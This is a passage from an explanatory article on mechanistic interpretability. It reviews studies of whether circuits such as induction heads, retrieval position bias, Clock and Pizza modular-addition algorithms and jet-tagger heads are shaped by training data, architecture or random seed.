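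reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Some values calculated from the curve show how rarer repetition has to be more dependable.

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |

The curve is only approximate. At a frequency of 0.1, for instance, induction heads already formed at a reliability of 0.3. The values also don't transfer directly to ordinary text, because the researchers allowed no repetition in the first half of each 64-token sequence and controlled it in the second half.

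Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the values were swapped. Both datasets contain the same number of repeated pairs (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), but copying the token that came next last time is correct 90% of the time in the first dataset and 10% of the time in the second.

Each combination had only one network, so any single result might be due to its random seed. But seed differences alone would be very unlikely to produce such a clear boundary, rather than successes and failures scattered across the grid.

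Aoyama and colleagues found a similar result with ordinary text. They selected passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair, keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. A larger share led to stronger induction heads, and none emerged when the share was only 30%.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for when induction heads start to form. If B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the number of updates to the weights is about

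e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Multiplying by B × C gives the number of training tokens. The last row below uses the settings of the Pythia models.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and including model size did not improve its predictions. This could explain why Tigges and colleagues found similar timing in Pythia models of different sizes. They dated the induction heads later, to about 2 billion tokens, but Aoyama and colleagues count from when the score begins to climb.

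The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both numbers include B × C. When the researchers instead predicted the number of updates for models they had left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

Unlike the frequency and reliability experiment, the formula does not isolate the effect of the data, because batch size is part of the training procedure. A longer context contains more repeated pairs, but it also puts more tokens into each update and gives a head more positions to search. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that having more positions to search could delay induction heads once contexts are long enough, in which case the formula would stop working.

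### Position bias in dense retrievers

Chowdhury's untrained transformers already gave some positions more influence than others. But Yu, Han and Park (2026) found in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* that a network's behaviour before training need not determine its behaviour afterwards. A dense retriever is a search system that turns a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Such systems tend to miss documents whose relevant passage comes late.

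The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into a beginning, a middle and an end. For each part, a language model wrote questions that should be answerable only from that part, and three other models had to agree that they were. The researchers then built four training sets of about 41,000 questions each, with the same mix of document lengths. In three of the sets, the answer was always in the same part of the document. In the fourth, the answers were spread evenly across the three parts.

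They trained eight pretrained models on each set. Four were encoders, such as BERT, in which every position can attend to every other, and four were decoders, which have a causal mask. The models also encoded position in different ways.

In all eight models, the retrieval bias followed the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a decoder from Alibaba, on questions grouped by how far into the passage the answer starts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right passage ranks nearer the top.

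| Position of answers in training | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

The opening of an article usually differs in content from its end, so the models might have learned to prefer a kind of content. To check this, the researchers moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of a document and left the other passages as they were. In the two models they tested, moving the passage changed the average score by 17 to 38 points out of 100 after training on one position, and by less than one point after balanced training.

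The training data reversed the original tendency for Qwen3's document vectors to depend mostly on the end of the document. Before this training, removing the last third of a document changed its vector about seven times as much as removing the first third. After training on documents with answers at the beginning, removing the first third had about nine times the effect of removing the last.

Most of the other models were a weaker test because they had little tendency to overcome. Yu and colleagues describe encoders as leaning towards the beginning and decoders towards the end, but their detailed measurements are less uniform. For example, GPT-2-medium and the encoder Longformer were nearly neutral, and BERT's bias was slightly U-shaped.

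The result also depends on the measure. GPT-2-medium's rankings on the main test followed the training data whether it had trained on answers at the beginning, the middle or the end. But when the researchers moved the relevant passage through ten positions in a document, the model's vector for the document was most similar to the query's when the passage came last, in all three cases.

All eight models had already trained on large amounts of text, so their starting weights reflected earlier data as well as their architectures. The study shows that later training can set the direction of the bias, but not whether the original tendencies came from the architecture. The main results also come from one training seed. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment for two models with three fresh samples of training examples, but they used the same seed.

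### Why the credit cannot always be divided

With evidence that both data and architecture matter, it's natural to ask how much each contributes. Sometimes the question has no answer. Suppose we train two architectures on two datasets and measure a behaviour, with these invented scores:

| | Data 1 | Data 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Architecture 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Architecture 2 with data 2 scores 0.1. If we switch to data 1 first, the score stays the same, and switching to architecture 1 then adds 0.8, so the architecture seems responsible for the whole increase. If we switch the architecture first, the score rises only when we switch the data, so the data seem responsible for all of it. If we start instead from architecture 1 with data 1, which scores 0.9, changing either one removes the whole 0.8, so each seems 100% responsible.

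This happens because the data and the architecture interact, meaning that the effect of the data depends on the architecture. Without an interaction, the scores could be, for example, 0.9 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.1 in the bottom row. Changing the data would then add 0.2 with either architecture, and changing the architecture would add 0.6 with either dataset, so we could say that the data account for a quarter of the difference between the best and worst scores.

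Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, will still divide the variation in the first table into percentages: a third for the architecture, a third for the data and a third for their interaction. But if we add a third architecture that scores 0.1 on both datasets, the shares become 40%, 20% and 40%. The data's share falls from 33% to 20%, although nothing about the first two architectures has changed. The percentages depend on which networks we choose to compare, so they do not measure how much of the behaviour in architecture 1 comes from its data.

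Yu and colleagues measured an interaction in BERT by training it once with its position embeddings and once with those embeddings fixed at zero. They then measured how much the retrieval score rose or fell each time the answer moved one step later.

| | Trained on answers at the beginning | Trained on answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| With position embeddings | −0.0297 | +0.0476 |
| Without position embeddings | +0.0010 | −0.0001 |

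When BERT had position embeddings, the training data determined the direction of the bias, but without them the data had almost no effect on it. BERT could still retrieve documents without the embeddings, so a general failure of the network does not explain the loss of the bias. BERT has no causal mask, so without position embeddings it has no direct information about the order of the tokens. In the same study, a decoder with no positional encoding still acquired the bias, perhaps because its causal mask supplied some information about position.

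### What else changes with the data

Changing the training data usually changes more than one thing. Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning increased when each character appeared in 20 people's handwriting instead of as a single repeated image. The variation made the task harder, but it hindered memorising the characters' labels more than looking back at examples in the context. The data therefore caused the increase, but partly by making memorisation harder.

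Data can also change the speed of learning. All the networks in the induction-head experiment trained on a billion tokens, but those whose data had little repetition had far fewer chances to benefit from copying. Some of them might have formed induction heads with longer training. A low score may therefore show only that the heads had not formed yet, and researchers who want to claim more would need to continue training until the score stops changing. This objection applies less to the comparison between the two datasets with equal numbers of repeated pairs, although the rate of successful copying still differs between them.

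Finally, new training data may remove the need for the behaviour. An induction head has little use in text without dependable repetition, so its absence doesn't show that a network could complete repeated sequences in another way. A mechanism can depend on the training data and still be the only one the architecture allows, as Ran-Milo's attention sink illustrates.

To challenge conditional forcing, we need data that lead a network to the same behaviour by a different mechanism. One unexplained result from Aoyama and colleagues might be an example. They trained some networks on artificial text in which the current token had no built-in influence on the next, but added very frequent and reliable repetition. These networks completed repeated random sequences well, yet no head scored highly on the attention test for induction. The researchers suggest that the networks may contain another mechanism.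 It's also possible that the usual mechanism is spread across several heads, which the test could miss because it counts only the best single head.

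## Changing the architecture, the size or the seed

Researchers can also keep the training data fixed and change the network's architecture, size or starting weights. If the behaviour changes too, the data alone do not determine it. These experiments are easy to overinterpret because changing one part of the setup usually changes something else as well.

### Giving one layer the missing step

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads cause in-context learning, so they looked for a design in which the heads would form more easily. An induction head needs keys that depend on the preceding token. In a standard transformer an earlier layer has to supply that information. Olsson and colleagues built it into the keys instead:

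new key at position j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and σ converts any number α into a value between 0 and 1. Each head learns its own α during training. If σ(α) is 1, the head has standard attention. If σ(α) is 0, each position has the key of the position before it. In the sequence A B X Y A, position 2 then has A's key. A query for A matches position 2 and the head copies B, so one layer is now enough.

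Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the sudden improvement, and deeper models might show it sooner. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. One-layer models gained the in-context learning they had lacked, and models with two or more layers gained it earlier in training. The change made less difference to larger models, for which Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence weak.

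The modified models were trained on the same kind of text as the standard ones and learned to use its earlier parts, so the text rewarded copying earlier patterns even though standard one-layer models did not learn to do it. Those models could not do it at any reasonable size, as the proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky suggests. When deeper models improve also depends on the architecture as well as the text, since they improved sooner once they no longer had to build the previous-token step.

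### What else a new architecture changes

A new design usually has a different number of weights. This one adds one weight per head, which is negligible, but adding a whole layer would not be. Peng and colleagues, for example, had to add feed-forward weights to their standard model to compare it fairly with a gated model.

The modified keys also change the network before training. If α starts at 0, then σ(α) is 0.5, and every key begins as an even mixture of two tokens' keys. The untrained network is then closer to having an induction head than a standard untrained network is. With the modified keys, training can improve the matching step directly, without first developing a useful head in another layer.

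The mixed keys may also have other uses. A head could use them to tell the "York" in "New York" from "York" alone, which might improve predictions without induction-style copying. So better in-context learning in the modified models does not by itself prove that they formed induction heads.

Mixing each key with the key from five positions earlier would check some of this. It would add the same number of weights and disturb the starting keys in a similar way, but a search for A would land five places after A, where copying the token would rarely help predict the next one. If one-layer models with this change still failed to acquire in-context learning, we could be more confident that access to the immediately preceding token made the difference.

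### Two ways to add on a circle

Changing the architecture can also change how a network does a task without affecting whether it succeeds. The best-known example is modular addition. Networks often arrange the numbers in a circle, as the ones with random layers did, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways they can add points on that circle.

In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles. If the numbers a and b have angles θ_a and θ_b, it can use the identity

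cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

and a similar one for the sine. Both need products of a's coordinates with b's. Attention can help to form these, because it multiplies values from one position by weights that can depend on another. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the right sum.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead:

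midpoint = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The first factor affects how far the midpoint is from the centre and which side it falls on. The part in brackets determines which line through the centre it lies on.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150, so their midpoint lies at 210 degrees from the centre. Twelve is at 0 degrees and two is at 60, so their midpoint lies at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to two o'clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. The line therefore gives the answer, whichever side the midpoint is on.

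A feed-forward layer can ignore the difference between the two ends by taking absolute values. It can compute each absolute value with two neurons that replace negative inputs with zero. For example, if φ is the direction of the midpoint, |cos φ| − |sin φ| roughly follows cos 2φ, and 2φ is the angle of the sum. The attention layer only has to average the two numbers, so it can give them equal weight whatever they are.

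On a single circle, the method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other. One and seven are opposite on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, but so is the midpoint of two and eight, which have a different sum. A network can get around this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on the others. Researchers can also use this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. On a single circle, a Pizza network's scores for the possible answers become less distinct as a and b approach opposite sides, whereas a Clock network's do not.

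Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition and varied how much attention could depend on the input, from constant attention to standard attention. Networks closer to constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, while those closer to standard attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, with a sharp change in between. The location of this change also depended on the network's width. Networks of both kinds solved the task, and some combined the algorithms or used more complicated ones.

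The standard architecture does not force a network to use the Clock. If we set a standard head's query weights to zero, all its scores are equal, and it gives every allowed position the same weight. A standard transformer can therefore carry out the Pizza algorithm too. If it usually learns the Clock, that is an inductive bias. Checkpoints and ablation would not show that the Pizza algorithm was possible, because a Clock circuit would appear during training and matter to the finished network whether or not the architecture forced it. The looser description "the network puts the numbers on circles" fits both algorithms, so these results do not count against the claim that any solution needs circles.

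### Why a larger network may have more options

A larger network can usually compute anything that a smaller one of the same design can. Its extra layers, heads and neurons can all output zero, and a layer that outputs zero leaves the residual stream unchanged. So the larger network has every solution available to the smaller one, and it may have others.

Only evidence against conditional forcing carries over from small networks to larger ones. If a small network solves a task without some mechanism, larger networks that can imitate it don't need the mechanism either. But a proof that every small network needs the mechanism does not establish whether larger ones do.

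Suppose the training text contains 10,000 names, each with a fixed number, and every name appears with its number shortly before the network has to recall it. A network that can store only 1,000 pairs has to look back at the text for most of the names. One that can store all 10,000 could rely on memory, but it may still learn to look back, since that also gives the right number and could be easier than memorising 10,000 pairs. Finding a mechanism for looking back in both networks would therefore not show that both needed it.

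### Induction heads in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the importance of two kinds of attention head in twelve models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. These were seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Their main measure was few-shot accuracy. A prompt contains ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to complete an eleventh.

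Yin and Steinhardt identified the first kind, induction heads, by their attention on repeated random tokens. The second kind, function-vector heads, output a representation of the task. To find these, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

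The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads had no members in common in seven of the twelve models, and little overlap in the others. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Ablating the strongest induction heads might therefore also remove heads that represented the task. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ran further experiments using mean ablation, in which they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

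They also measured in-context learning the way Olsson and colleagues had, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The two measures gave different results.

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads does much more |
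| Difference in loss | Below 160 million, removing either kind has about the same effect as removing random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but their lead shrinks as models grow |

Size cannot be the only reason some models have low function-vector scores, although the few-shot accuracy results might suggest that small models have to rely on copying while larger ones can represent the task more abstractly. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the 70-million-parameter model may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge, since its scores are very low, but Llama 2 7B also has low scores. The highest scores are in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size. Pythia 410M has 384 heads with 64 entries each, whereas Pythia 1B has 128 heads with 256 entries each. The two models therefore differ in the number and width of their heads as well as in total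 parameters.

The 2% rule also covers different numbers of heads at different sizes, from about one in the 70-million-parameter model to about 20 in the largest Pythia model. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads from the smallest model, they spared only one function-vector head, so the ablation may have removed other heads with the same function. This could make induction heads look more important in the small model than they are.

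In all seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads with high function-vector scores at the end of training had high induction scores earlier, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. If so, a small model that learns more slowly might need longer training to develop strong function-vector heads. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this hypothesis. Researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still formed, as Yin and Steinhardt propose.

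### When some runs never learn

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, varied the size and the seed by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, ten times each. In one test, the prompt gave a string of numbers and then repeated all but the last one, which the model had to supply. They counted the model as successful once it ranked the right number as most likely.

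Some of the smaller models had not succeeded by the end of training, although others of the same size had. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier, but the timing varied between runs at every size.

A single success at the smaller size shows that a network of that size can do the task and that the data can teach it. If Baherwani and colleagues had trained only one small model and it had failed, they might have wrongly blamed the network's size or the data. The ten successes at a larger size are good evidence that success is common in larger models, but they don't show that training will always produce it. If one run in five failed on average, ten runs would still all succeed about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

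Success came suddenly, when heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to attend to the previous token or to the number to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do much of the rest of the task, but its heads were not yet attending to the right tokens.

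A simpler experiment shows that the seed can affect how a network learns a task. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on sequences of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output depended on three of the random bits, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The loss fell in sudden steps, and in the step the researchers examined closely, two heads together learned which three bits one output depended on. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part was learning which bits to attend to.

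In many experiments, the seed determines the order of the training data as well as the starting weights, and sometimes which parts of the network are disabled at each step. If two runs with different seeds behave differently, any of these could be responsible. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, researchers need to redraw them while keeping every other random choice fixed.

### Three circuits in competition

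Musat and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting weights in their three-layer transformer with one head per layer, where an induction circuit can use any two of the layers. The tokens' codes changed from one training sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise the answers and had to form an induction circuit.

They trained several thousand networks, setting the initial strength of two of the possible matching steps (a later head's search for an earlier head's tag) to random values between 0 and 0.6 and starting the other parts of the circuits at zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

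| Layers in the circuit | Matching step | Starting weights that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Layer 2 matches tags from layer 1 | Both varied steps are strong |
| 1 and 3 | Layer 3 matches tags from layer 1 | The layer 2 step is strong |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 3 matches tags from layer 2 | Its own matching step is strong |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins when its own parts start out strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a strong matching step in layer 2, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 wins only if both it and one of the competing circuits start out strong.

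Musat and colleagues explain this by what the circuits share. The two that begin in layer 1 need the same previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The third does the previous-token step in layer 2 and competes with both. Giving this third circuit a head start hinders the one in layers 1 and 3, which can make it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. Their training plots seem to fit this explanation.

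The networks were much simpler than ordinary ones. After every training step, the researchers removed any change outside seven chosen directions in weight space, all of which were parts of these three circuits. The networks therefore couldn't learn pointer arithmetic, for example, so the fact that they all used an induction circuit isn't evidence that ordinary networks must. The experiment shows that small differences in the starting weights can determine where a circuit forms, even when the architecture, data and final behaviour are the same.

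### A circuit that kept its head numbers

In other networks, the same circuit seems to form every time. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a transformer to distinguish jets (sprays of particles from high-energy collisions) produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks or gluons. They trained it with five different seeds and analysed four layers with four heads each.

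The five networks were almost equally accurate. Given one random jet of each kind, each network gave the top-quark jet the higher score about 98% of the time. Rai and Ganguly set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much less confidently the network identified top-quark jets. The same six heads mattered most in every network, though their order varied. When the researchers kept only these six heads in one network, it still ranked the jets correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

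Rai and Ganguly see this stability as an early sign that the circuit comes from the data and the training objective, not from the random starting weights. If the seeds changed the starting weights, the result counts against the idea that the circuit depends on them. But all five networks shared an architecture as well as the data and objective. If the architecture forced any successful network to have this circuit, all five would have it too. The stability is about as probable under either explanation, so it gives us no reason to favour the data and objective over the architecture.

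The architecture could easily influence this result. The network adds a term to each attention score that depends on how the two particles are related, such as the angle between them. Rai and Ganguly found that the network's internal values encoded physical measures built from groups of particles better than measures built around the jet's main axes. They link this difference to how the architecture handles pairs of particles. Training the same architecture on a different task, such as distinguishing quark jets from gluon jets, could test the role of the data. If the same structure appeared, it would be less likely to depend on top quarks.

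The same head numbers also recurred, which is surprising. Musat and colleagues used one head per layer, so the layer number identified the head. When a layer has several heads, their numbers are normally just labels, because swapping all the weights of head 1 with those of head 3 leaves the layer's function unchanged. If the starting weights are drawn independently, a role that one head performs is equally likely to fall to any of the four. The chance that it falls to the same head number in all five networks is (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256.

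The jet classifier differs slightly because heads with the same number in different layers share the bonus for pairs of particles. Swapping heads 1 and 3 in only one layer would therefore change what the network computes, but swapping them in every layer, along with their bonuses, would not. The four heads can be renumbered like this in 24 ways, each giving a different set of numbers for the six important heads. If the starting weights were independent and not biased towards particular head numbers, the chance of getting the same six in all five networks would be at most (1/24)^4, or about 1 in 330,000.

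The seeds may not have changed the starting weights. In describing the training, Rai and Ganguly list seeds 0 to 4 but do not say what each one controlled. If all five runs began with the same weights and differed only in, say, the order of the data, we would expect slightly different networks in which the same heads often took on the same roles. Or the researchers may have matched the heads by function before comparing their numbers, which would make the result much less surprising.

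Comparing the five networks' weights before training would settle this. If they were the same, the experiment would show only that the circuit is stable under whatever the seeds did change. If they differed, the recurring numbers would need another explanation, such as an asymmetry in the code.

When the starting weights differ, researchers should compare heads by what they do rather than by their numbers. Two networks could form the same circuit from differently numbered heads, and averaging the importance of "head 1" across them would hide the similarity. Rai and Ganguly traced the flow of information between heads only in the network with seed 0. They expect the pattern to hold in the others but acknowledge they have not tested this.
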